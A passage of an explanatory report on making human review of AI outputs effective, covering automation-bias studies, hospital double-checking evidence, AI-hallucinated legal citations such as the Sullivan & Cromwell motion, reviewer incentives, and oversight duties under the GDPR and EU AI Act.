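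Reviewers can easily reach their own answer before seeing the automated output when that answer is short, such as an amount, a diagnosis code or a yes or no. With a long text, they would have to do the whole job again. It is less work for them to list what a correct output must contain before opening the draft. A doctor might note "stop the tablets" and "come in today", then look for both in the reply. The list also helps reviewers catch omissions, which are hard to notice in a draft that reads smoothly.

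For some work, redoing the job may take no longer than checking the automated output. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that editing AI drafts may take doctors longer than writing the replies themselves. Where that is true, the doctor may as well write the reply and then use the AI draft to check for anything missing.

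The machine's stated confidence can sway a reviewer as much as its answer can. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army reserve officer and data scientist, recommends hiding the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. An organisation can still use confidence to decide which outputs to check, because the software can sort the queue by confidence without showing the reviewer the score.

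### Putting the raw evidence within reach

To judge an output independently, a reviewer needs information other than the output itself. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants with help from a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title.

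These errors were visible only to people who clicked through from the dashboard's front page to an applicant's background. People who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second, though some of that may reflect the kind of person who opens more pages.

The researchers also varied the front page. Half the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The people with separate ratings spent longer on the front page, 181 seconds against 106 in the first task, but they did not look any further into the underlying pages, which held the evidence.

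Making the evidence quick to reach probably helps more. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that the most effective remedies for automation bias reduced the user's mental load, such as better interfaces and fewer distractions. Lyell and Coiera measure how hard an output is to check by the number of steps it takes. Talbert similarly says of targeting software that people will approve a target if questioning it takes five clicks and approving it takes one. An insurer's review screen could open the patient's record at the relevant page, beside the proposed decision, and make "query" as easy to press as "approve".

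The reviewer also needs access to material that the machine did not select. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. A role-player left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's footage lower. After another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage manually and recognised him by his uneven walk. An analyst who could open only the top-ranked clips would have missed him. This is a single anecdote, but a lawyer who reads only the passages that a research tool quotes can miss something important in the same way.

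A machine's explanation of its answer does not replace evidence. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite studies in which explanations made automation bias worse because they increased trust without good reason. In the meal experiment, people followed the AI's wrong choice 64 percent of the time with its explanation on screen.

### Naming the evidence that settled it

Reviewers can have the evidence open and still not use it. One remedy is to make them state the reason for their decision. Talbert suggests that before authorising a strike, the decision-maker should explain in one plain sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and should wait if they can't. He offers this as professional advice, which he hasn't tested, and warns that people under pressure can end up going through such steps mechanically.

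The nearest experiments are about accountability. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants before they began that they were responsible for their performance. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, those participants checked the machine's recommendations more and made significantly better decisions than people who had not been told this.

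Kupfer and colleagues then tried something similar with their recruiters, but it did not work. One group read that the law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning. A second group read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A control group got only basic instructions.

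The people with the responsibility notice felt more responsible but did not check significantly more than the control group. Those who read the error warning checked more on some measures. In the first task, they opened an average of 15.2 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. Neither message significantly improved the choice of applicants, but all three groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 correct choices out of five, which left little room to improve. The warning had a clearer effect on confidence than on accuracy, since the warned group rated its own decisions more highly than the control group did.

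Some of the warned group's extra effort also went to pages that could not reveal the errors. In the second task, the group opened more of the pages about applicants' backgrounds, where the planted errors were, but that difference could be due to chance. The only statistically significant increases were in its use of chatbot interview transcripts. People given a general warning know to look harder but not where to look. Watson and Sides recommend that the person checking understand which failure the check is meant to catch and the consequences of that failure. For example, a claims reviewer can look for a specific error if the warning is "This tool sometimes applies last year's policy terms" rather than "AI can make mistakes."

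Responsibility may have helped in one experiment and not in the other because people respond to it differently. Hondrich and Ruschemeier point out that accountable people may check the output, or may prepare to look good. Their response seems to depend partly on whether they feel responsible for the process or for the outcome. A meta-analysis that Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite found that accountability for the process worked better on easy tasks, and accountability for the outcome on hard ones. There is no settled method, but a "you are responsible" notice looks weak on its own.

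Asking reviewers for the decisive evidence at least ties their responsibility to something they have to do. It works best if they cannot supply the answer from the output alone. Anyone can paraphrase the AI's explanation, or have another AI do it. A page number in the medical record, or the name of the test that an engineer ran, takes less time to write and is easy for an auditor to look up. But a reviewer may stop at the first passage that supports the output, so for high-risk outputs it is worth also asking for the strongest evidence against it.

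### Checklists and forced pauses

A checklist helps when the reviewer would otherwise forget a step. Watson and Sides say it should specify which quantities, values or calculations to check and from which sources, and should be kept short by leaving out unlikely and harmless errors.

People do skip items on long lists. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation with doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double-check for an opioid dose. About half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30 percent did any given one of the other items. They were generally attentive, noticing or avoiding a median of six of the eight hazards and errors in the exercise. But only 55 percent caught a documented allergy, and the same percentage caught a wrong drug. A three-item list with the allergy and the drug at the top might have worked better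 than the full seven.

A forced pause is easier to enforce because the software can impose it. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment did about as well as the other forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to form their own answer during the wait and then test the AI's explanation against it. If that is why the pause works, it has to come before the answer appears, with the evidence already on screen. The experiment gives no support for showing the answer immediately and greying out the "approve" button for half a minute.

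Pauses also take time. For the four-person team in the previous section's worked example, a 30-second pause on each of 400 outputs would take 200 minutes a day, about 14 percent of their reviewing time. Pausing only on the 40 high-risk outputs would take 20 minutes.

People may skip any of these steps when they hurry. When the cervical screeners sped up, the steps they dropped, such as consulting colleagues, were left to their own judgement. Reviewers are less likely to skip a step if they cannot finish without it, so the few most important steps should be built into the review screen, and the rest can stay in the training manual.

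### Adding a second reviewer

When a check fails, organisations often add a second checker. Hospitals have decades of experience with this, and many require two nurses to verify certain drugs before giving them to a patient.

#### What double-checking achieves in hospitals

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children in hospital. According to the abstract, which the nursing website IVTeam reproduces in *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*, nurses nearly always carried out the required double-checks, but the checks were rarely independent, which a signature would not show. Most were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew what the first expected. This happens if one nurse holds out a syringe and says "five milligrams,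 all right?"

Errors were no fewer and no less serious with primed double-checks than when a single nurse checked alone. The double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Compliance was almost perfect, so a hospital that tracked only compliance would have concluded that the rule was working.

Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a summary of the study, reports one encouraging result: errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose that the rules let them give alone. This may be because a nurse who asks for help has a real doubt, which gives the second nurse a question to answer. But the study was observational, and nurses who volunteer for an extra check may be more careful anyway.

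The wider evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review that Westbrook also worked on, found ten observational studies and three randomised trials, one of them in a simulated setting. According to NursingCenter's digest of the review (2019), only seven of the 13 studies tested whether double-checking was associated with fewer errors. Summaries of the review also differ on its results, with PSNet (2019) counting one high-quality study in favour of double-checking and NursingCenter counting two.

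The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies are scarce but argued that hospitals should keep using independent double-checks judiciously. The two positions are fairly close. If most double-checks are not independent, studies of double-checking mostly don't measure the effect of independent checks, and their value remains largely unknown.

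*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that were still correctable when nurses double-checked the drug. The double-checks caught none of them. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not notice the error. In the other 15, they apparently never checked that step. A short checklist might have helped with those 15, but catching the other 14 required someone to work out the dose from scratch.

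#### Why two people may check less than one

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, lists practical obstacles (interruptions, high workload, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse) as well as a feeling that the check is unnecessary.

Having a second person check the work can itself cause problems. At the nuclear site that Watson and Sides describe, staff relied on someone else to spot errors, and people checking a superior's work might not raise their concerns. Watson and Sides also imagine two pairs of operators whose signatures for the same check would look the same. In one pair, each person carries out the full check at a different time, while in the other, one person does it and the other watches.

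In experiments by the psychologist Dietlind Helene Cymek, people put less effort into monitoring a machine when they shared the task with someone else. Hondrich and Ruschemeier call this diffusion of responsibility and list it among the likely causes of automation bias. It can also happen when people share the task with a machine.

#### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of errors. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss a share *m* × *m*. In practice they tend to miss the same errors, and the correlation ρ (rho) measures the strength of this tendency. It is 0 when their misses are unrelated and 1 when they miss exactly the same errors.

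To get the formula, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, *m*², plus the covariance, which here is ρ*m*(1 − *m*). So

share both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m).

| Correlation (ρ), with m = 0.2 | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
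| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

An organisation that multiplies two reviewers' 20 percent miss rates and expects only 4 percent of errors to get past both is assuming that their misses are uncorrelated. This is hard to achieve even when the reviewers have no contact with each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. If both reviewers always catch the easier half of the errors and each independently misses 40 percent of the harder half, each still misses 20 percent overall, but 8 percent get past both, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of 0.25.

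Primed checks raise the correlation, and so does showing both reviewers the machine's answer, because the same wrong suggestion misleads them both even if they never speak to each other. The cervical smear figures give a rough idea of how high the correlation can get. If each screener misses a fifth of mildly abnormal smears, and a rescreener finds only 30 percent of those the first one missed, ρ is about 0.6.

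By the same formula, paying for a second reviewer can make checking worse if both reviewers put in less effort. When ρ is 0.5, two reviewers together miss more errors than one attentive reviewer, who misses 20 percent, once each of them misses more than about 31 percent. A modest drop in effort is enough to cause this.

Even when neither reviewer relaxes, a second reviewer is often more useful checking outputs that nobody has reviewed. With *m* at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, if a colleague has already reviewed outputs containing 100 errors, a second reviewer will find 8 more. With the same effort, that reviewer would find 80 of 100 errors in unreviewed outputs. A second review therefore makes sense mainly when an error would do at least ten times as much harm as one in an unreviewed output, or when every output already gets one good review.

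For those outputs, the organisation should try to lower the correlation between the two checks. Watson and Sides recommend separating them in time and place and giving the second reviewer different sources of information. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, and preferably not the machine's either. It also helps if the second reviewer doesn't report to the first.

### A check for AI-drafted legal citations

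A law firm could combine these choices to check a court filing drafted with AI. The lawyer who will sign the filing receives a list of the cited cases, each with its reference and the legal question it is supposed to answer, but without the tool's summary or quotations. For each case, the lawyer follows a link to the full judgment in a database of court decisions and writes one line on how the court answered the question. The screen shows what the draft claims only after the lawyer has written this line, which stays on record even if the lawyer later agrees with the draft. The lawyer then enters the number of the paragraph that supports the claim and completes a four-item checklist: the case exists, the quoted words appear in it, it supports the point, and no later decision has overturned it. The checklist opens with a warning that the tool sometimes invents cases and sometimes cites real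 ones for points they do not support. There is no timer, because the lawyer already has to stop and read to find the paragraph. If the lawyer's line and the draft disagree, a colleague reads the judgment before anyone changes either. A second lawyer, who does not report to the first, checks only the few citations on which the argument depends, working from the same list of cases on another day without seeing the first lawyer's notes.

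## Making the check binding inside an organisation

A law firm can put a citation check like this one in its manual and still file citations that nobody checked. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, did so in April 2026 and then had to tell a judge which safeguards it had relied on. It had written clear rules and trained its lawyers in them, so the case suggests that policy and training alone may not ensure that lawyers do the check.

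### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

The firm represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, part of a group whose owner faces US charges of wire fraud and money laundering. On 9 April the firm filed an emergency motion with the federal bankruptcy court in New York, asking for temporary orders, some of them *ex parte* (without notice to the other side).

Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who acted for the other side, found the errors. They complained that words the motion quoted "do not appear in chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code", according to City AM's *Elite law firm apologises for AI 'hallucinations' in bankruptcy case*. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports that the motion also cited a case that did not exist. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, learned of the problem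 on the evening of Thursday 16 April. He called Boies Schiller the next day to thank them and apologise, and wrote to the judge on Saturday.

In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the errors included AI "hallucinations" and attached three pages of corrections. The corrections cover 21 paragraphs of the motion and another 21 in five other documents, where the firm did not think AI had caused the errors. Many fix wrong page numbers or dates, but others fix more serious errors. For example, the original motion presented the phrase "on an ex parte basis" as a quotation from the Bankruptcy Code, and the corrected motion drops it.

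Dietderich also wrote that the firm's lawyers could use generative AI tools only after completing two training modules, and that the firm tracked and verified completion. The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and warned that failing to verify AI output independently was a violation of firm policy. The office manual required them to check every answer and citation from an AI program. The firm also had an ordinary review process for legal citations. The lawyers on this motion did not follow the AI policy, Dietderich wrote, and the citation review then missed both the AI's errors and others that seem to have been human mistakes.

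The letter and the press coverage show that lawyers did not follow the rule when preparing this emergency motion, but they do not establish that haste was the cause. Dietderich did not tell the judge who drafted the motion, how long they had, or why nobody verified the output. The lawyers may have run short of time, trusted the tool, expected the citation review to catch any mistakes, or not known that a colleague's draft contained AI text. Each cause would need a different remedy. According to Legal Cheek, the firm has not disclosed who was responsible or whether it disciplined anyone.

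The firm had one hard control, which stopped lawyers from opening the AI tools until they had finished the training. The letter describes no similar block on filing, such as a system that holds a motion back until someone has recorded which judgments they opened. After the citation review, the next people to check the motion worked for the opposing side. If a request is *ex parte*, the judge may act before the opposing side has read the papers, so even their check can come too late.

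The case continued despite the errors. Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) records that on 22 April the judge allowed the liquidators to start gathering information in the United States. Dietderich wrote that the firm was considering whether to strengthen its training and its review process. The review process looks like the better place to start, because the lawyers had already received the training.

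### What each means of enforcement proves

Organisations have six main ways to make people check, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Means | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The organisation told people to check | Whether anyone did |
| Training | Named people completed it | Whether they apply it at work |
| Signed attestation | A named person claims to have checked | Whether the claim is true |
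| Gate | An authorised person approved before release | Whether that person read anything |
| Separation of producer and approver | Someone other than the producer approved | Whether they judged independently |
| Consequences for missed errors | The reviewer has something to lose | Errors that never come to light |

An organisation still needs written policies and training, even though they are weaker measures. It cannot fairly discipline someone for breaking a rule it never wrote down, and a lawyer who has never heard of invented citations will not look for them. But neither gives a busy person more time or makes the check easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a long guide to running AI coding tools, objects that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait".

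#### Attestations

Tricia Lindsay, a New York lawyer, filed two briefs that cited numerous nonexistent cases. When the court asked how she had drafted them, she swore that she manually checks case names, docket numbers and citations against legal databases. The judge found that she obviously had not done so here, because a manual check of any fabricated citation would have exposed it at once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reprints the ruling.

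Lindsay described her "typical" process but never expressly swore that she had followed it for these briefs. To prevent this, an attestation should name the document, the date and the sources the signer opened. Anyone who signs without checking has then made a specific false statement, which is easier to prove than carelessness.

#### Gates

A gate that blocks unapproved outputs works however busy people are. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes its author's website, where AI agents can propose changes but cannot publish a page or write to the live database. To keep unchecked work from getting through, an organisation should tie each approval to one exact version of the output, so that nobody can alter it afterwards, and should log every administrator override.

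But people can give a required check less and less attention over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of a reviewer's experience, comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the total length of comments fell from 18.6 to 13.5 words. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate hardly changed commented about as much as before.

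The paper interprets this as a sign of declining effort. The agents' code may also have improved, or reviewers may have learned which faults do not matter, and a reviewer can read carefully without commenting. The gate's records could not show whether effort had declined, because careful and careless approvals look the same in them.

#### Separation

AI tools make it less obvious who produced the work, so the rule should treat whoever prompted the tool as the producer. Otherwise a developer can ask an agent for a change, approve it as the agent's "reviewer", and satisfy the rule without involving anyone else.

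A second AI tool does not count as a separate approver either. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

Even a reviewer from another firm can miss made-up material from a colleague's AI tool. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that Boies Schiller had to apologise to a federal judge in Washington earlier in 2026. A lawyer at another firm had used AI on their joint filing, and Boies Schiller's lawyers had not caught the errors.

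#### Consequences

After two of its lawyers cited nonexistent cases, Morgan & Morgan reminded its more than 1,000 lawyers that they could be fired for using fictitious case law in a filing, according to Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. The risk of being fired gives people an extra reason to check, one that a policy alone does not provide.

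The penalty should fall on people who had a real chance to check. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its false citations. The judge fined two other lawyers and spared him, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. An employer should also treat someone who did the required check but missed a hard error differently from someone who never opened the evidence. If it punishes both alike, reviewers will hide their misses, and the organisation will lose its best source of information about the errors that get through.

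### Why reviewers approve quickly

Even when a check is mandatory, the reviewer decides how carefully to do it. In *The Evaluation Tax*, a January 2026 article from CAMO, a research centre at the University of Hong Kong, the economists Fahn and Li argue that AI makes this decision harder to influence. A polished document used to be some evidence of effort. Now anyone can produce one with little effort, while the work of checking it remains largely invisible. Employers judge people on documents, slides and finished analyses, so people put their effort into those. Fahn and Li regard this as a rational response to rewards rather than a failure of work ethic.

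In *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, Fahn and another colleague, Jie Gong, apply the argument to reviewers. They expect reviewers to rubber-stamp outputs if the firm rewards them mainly for speed, and to give the work less attention if they bear no consequences for errors.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, express the same conflict mathematically. In simplified form, a worker who has handed a task to an AI tool compares

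chance the AI is wrong × chance of finding the error × personal gain from fixing it

with the effort of checking. The employer would make the same comparison with its own gain, which is usually larger. In the paper's illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker stops checking sooner than the institution would like. The change can also be abrupt. Two workers with almost the same skill at finding errors may behave very differently, one verifying the AI's work and the other passing it on unchecked. Neither has to be biased or mistaken about the AI for this to happen.

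An automated first check further weakens the incentive to check carefully. Fahn and Li point to evidence that people scrutinise work less once an algorithm has examined it, because they think a careful look is less likely to find anything.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar mechanism with AI models as the reviewers. They checked briefs for a client and could look up the underlying figures. When they were told truthfully that 30 percent of drafts were wrong, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were instead told the error rate was 3 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it. People may respond less consistently, but the experiment suggests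 an easy precaution, which is to tell reviewers how often the tool, or the scanner that checked it first, has actually been wrong.

### What Fahn and Li propose, and what it would cost

The first of Fahn and Li's two proposals is to move verification to an earlier stage, so that people spend less time reading finished output and more time defining what would make it correct. A software team can agree on specifications and tests before an agent writes any code. A law firm might let its tool cite only judgments that a lawyer has already read. This takes skilled people's time at the start. Fahn and Li also accept that much of the work in strategy, policy and consulting depends on judgement that nobody can specify in advance.

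For that work, they propose that firms stop rewarding volume and speed, and instead count catching a subtle error or challenging a plausible but wrong conclusion towards promotion. The most direct drawback is that experienced people draft less because they review more. In the earlier worked example, the team would need six more reviewers to check all 400 daily outputs carefully. At six hours each and $60 an hour, they would cost $2,160 a day, not counting the value of the work they would otherwise have done.

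Firms may also have to pay more for care. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker whose effort the employer cannot observe. The employer sees only whether the output turns out well, and the worst it can do is pay nothing. Careless work sometimes turns out well anyway. The worker will take care only if the pay lost through occasional failure outweighs the effort saved, so

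pay needed for careful work = extra effort that care takes ÷ chance that careless work fails.

The paper assumes that AI makes careless work much easier and careful work only a little easier. In a hypothetical example, good output is worth $200 and careless work succeeds 80 percent of the time.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's effort, careful work | $30 | $25 |
| Worker's effort, careless work | $20 | $5 |
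| Pay needed for careful work | $50 | $100 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | $150 | $100 |
| Firm's profit from careless work | $140 | $155 |

With AI, careful and careless work both take less effort, but the difference in effort between them doubles, and so does the pay needed to get careful work. The firm now earns more by accepting careless work, for which it pays only enough to cover the worker's effort. Careful work would still create more value in total ($175 compared with $155), but too much of it would go to the worker. Fahn and colleagues call the result a "bad job", with low pay and little room for judgement or responsibility. Fahn and Li expect firms to drift towards such jobs if they change neither the process nor the rewards.

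The model assumes that every failure is discovered, which favours employers. If only half were, the pay needed for careful work with AI would double again to $200, the whole value of the output. Employers can therefore lower the pay needed for careful work by finding more of the missed errors.

Penalties run into the same difficulty. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes a fine for an employee who approves a defect, set so that

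chance of an audit × fine = damage from the defect.

If a bad approval does $2,000 of damage and the firm audits 5 percent of approvals, the fine would have to be $40,000 for the expected fine to equal the damage. Few employees could pay that. Auditing half of the approvals would lower the fine to $4,000 but take far more work. A firm can use milder consequences, such as withdrawing someone's right to approve, but it can't expect a rare penalty to have much effect unless people consider it severe.

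The evidence on bonuses is mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites earlier research in which higher pay for performance reduced over-reliance on AI. But in its own study, a bonus for accuracy did not make raters more accurate overall or reduce their reliance on wrong AI answers. Extra pay is unlikely to help a reviewer who has no good way of finding the error. If the bonus is paid for each error found, reviewers can earn it by reporting trivial mistakes. Rewarding them for finding seeded errors is fairer, because the organisation knows how many there were and how serious they were.

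### Writing an exception for emergencies

Some outputs cannot wait for the full check. A software team may have to release a fix while customers' payments are failing, and a liquidator may need a court order before someone moves the money. If the rule allows no exceptions, people will break it when they have to, and nobody will know how often. Little research directly covers how to write such an exception, but the weaknesses of ordinary approvals suggest some sensible terms.

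1. **Who may grant it.** A named manager decides, with a deputy for nights and weekends. It should be neither the person who produced the output nor the one whose deadline is at risk. The manager records what harm waiting would do. That a client wants the work today is not enough.
2. **How long it lasts.** The exception covers one output and expires within hours, say 24. Anyone who wants to extend it needs a new decision from someone more senior.
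3. **What people still check.** The exception should shorten the check where possible instead of removing it. For a court filing, a lawyer can at least confirm that each case exists and contains the quoted words, and leave the question of later decisions until afterwards.
4. **What happens afterwards.** Someone who did not work on the output completes the full check by the end of the next working day, and tells anyone who relied on it about any errors. They also record whether the emergency was real.

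The fourth term helps only if people can still correct the output. Sullivan & Cromwell took nine days to correct its motion, and learned of the errors only because the other side told it. Where an error could do irreversible harm within hours, the organisation should keep a reviewer on call and allow no exceptions.

The organisation should also count the exceptions. The team in the worked example handles 40 high-risk outputs a day, and a fifth of them are wrong. If it grants one exception a week, it releases an unchecked error about once every five weeks. If it grants four a day, a tenth of its high-risk outputs skip the check and it releases about four unchecked errors a week. At that rate, exceptions have become routine and the rule has lapsed in practice, even if it is still in the manual.

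A limit set in advance makes this harder to ignore. For example, if exceptions exceed 2 percent of high-risk outputs in a month, management has to add reviewers, move the deadlines or openly change the rule. Who asks for exceptions also matters, since a cluster of requests from one team may mean that its deadlines never allowed for checking. A busy quarter with no requests may also be a bad sign, because people may have stopped asking.

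Work can also bypass human review without anyone requesting an exception. At the company with the mandate to double output, He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. Late in the study period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Its merge and reversal rates stayed stable, so a manager who watched only those figures would have seen nothing unusual. An organisation should therefore count every output that skips human review, including those officially allowed to skip it.

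### Confining strict rules to costly errors

The main objection to strict rules is that they slow useful work and encourage people to get round them. Strict checks do cause delay. In the traditional citation check described by Above the Law (2026), a legal news site, a junior lawyer prints out and checks every case, and a more experienced lawyer then does the same. The site defends the method but admits that it is inefficient. Slow checks can also achieve nothing, as happened with the hospitals' primed double-checks.

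People can also evade the check in predictable ways. If the strict check applies only to AI-written text, a lawyer can avoid it by not mentioning the AI. If it applies only to large code changes, a developer can split one into several small ones. Two overworked reviewers can agree to approve each other's work. A rule that covers every citation in a court filing, whether a person or an AI wrote it, at least removes the reason to hide the tool. Making the check easier also helps, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* even argues that verifying an output should take less effort than accepting it uncritically.

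The best reply is to apply the strict rules only where errors would be serious. The Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation would send a firm's scarce experts to the same places. In the worked example, a gate, a separate approver and a nine-minute check for each of the 40 high-risk outputs would take six hours a day, a quarter of the team's reviewing time. The other 360 could go out without waiting for approval, and reviewers could check a random sample.

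People under pressure will then be tempted to call their work low-risk, so someone other than the producer should decide the category, and part of the random sample should be used to find misclassified outputs. Limiting the rule to high-risk work also does little for an organisation whose work is nearly all high-risk. Almost any filing by a bankruptcy practice can mislead a court, so the practice has to allow for checking time in its deadlines and fees, or take on less work.

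## What laws and courts require of a human reviewer

The law sometimes requires an organisation to check certain outputs strictly. If an automated output could lead to someone being refused a loan or sent a tax demand, European law may require a human to review it, and a signature alone does not count as a review. Courts also enforce a duty to check, though mostly after something has gone wrong.

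### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human look at the case.

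An organisation cannot stop a decision from being "solely" automated by adding a person who just clicks "approve". European data protection authorities ruled this out in their guidelines on Article 22. Under the guidelines, as quoted in the Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

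So the quality of the review determines whether Article 22 applies. An insurer's automated refusals fall outside the article if claims handlers really examine them. If the handlers only rubber-stamp them, the article applies as if there were no handlers, and the insurer needs one of the exceptions.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. According to Eerste Kamer (2025), a Dutch parliamentary paper, the court ruled that a decision on someone's application counts as automated if it depends mainly on the computed score, even when a human takes the final step. A company that sells scores therefore can't assume that its customers' staff will supply the human review.

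The United Kingdom has since written the test into its own version of the GDPR. The ICO, the country's data protection regulator, explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that a decision is solely automated under Article 22A if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. It splits the duty of human oversight between the company that develops a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

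Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that buys a well-designed hiring tool would still breach Article 26 if it left oversight to an untrained temp who wasn't allowed to reject the tool's recommendations.

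Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections, because the error warning in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment did not significantly improve the recruiters' choices.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An officer who shows a colleague the match and asks "that's him, isn't it?" has probably not met this requirement. But EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

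Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so the delay does not permit token review in the meantime.

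### Turning the guidance into tests

Neither law sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that the reviewer must find. Regulators' guidance is more concrete. In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, which explains why human review often fails. In May 2026 it followed this with a self-assessment list, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*.

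The Dutch questions below come from the Dutch authority's March 2025 consultation draft. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. The final version covers the same topics, including workload and the power to override, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) links to an English version.

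| | EDPS checklist | Dutch draft | A test to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Are timeframes realistic, with breaks after demanding decisions? | How long do reviewers usually have, and does that suit the decision? | Time several careful reviews and compare them with the time staff get |
| Workload | Is there a maximum per shift, and are reviewers free of other tasks? | Is there a minimum number of decisions a day? | Look for a ceiling, and for any target that acts as a floor |
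| Information | Do reviewers see reasons in plain language and a confidence score? | Do reviewers know more than the algorithm, and can they correct its data? | Ask a reviewer to find and correct a fact the system got wrong |
| Power to overrule | Can reviewers override a decision, or halt the whole system, without reprisal? | How often do reviewers overrule, and what happens to them when they do? | Follow several overrides through to the final decision |

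These criteria are not formal legal tests. The EDPS states that its checklist is not a formal compliance test. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, presents its guidance as practical help, although Digital Policy Alert writes that the guidance "mandates" and "requires" things. But an organisation that does badly on most of these criteria will find it hard to argue that its reviews are meaningful.

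#### Time and workload

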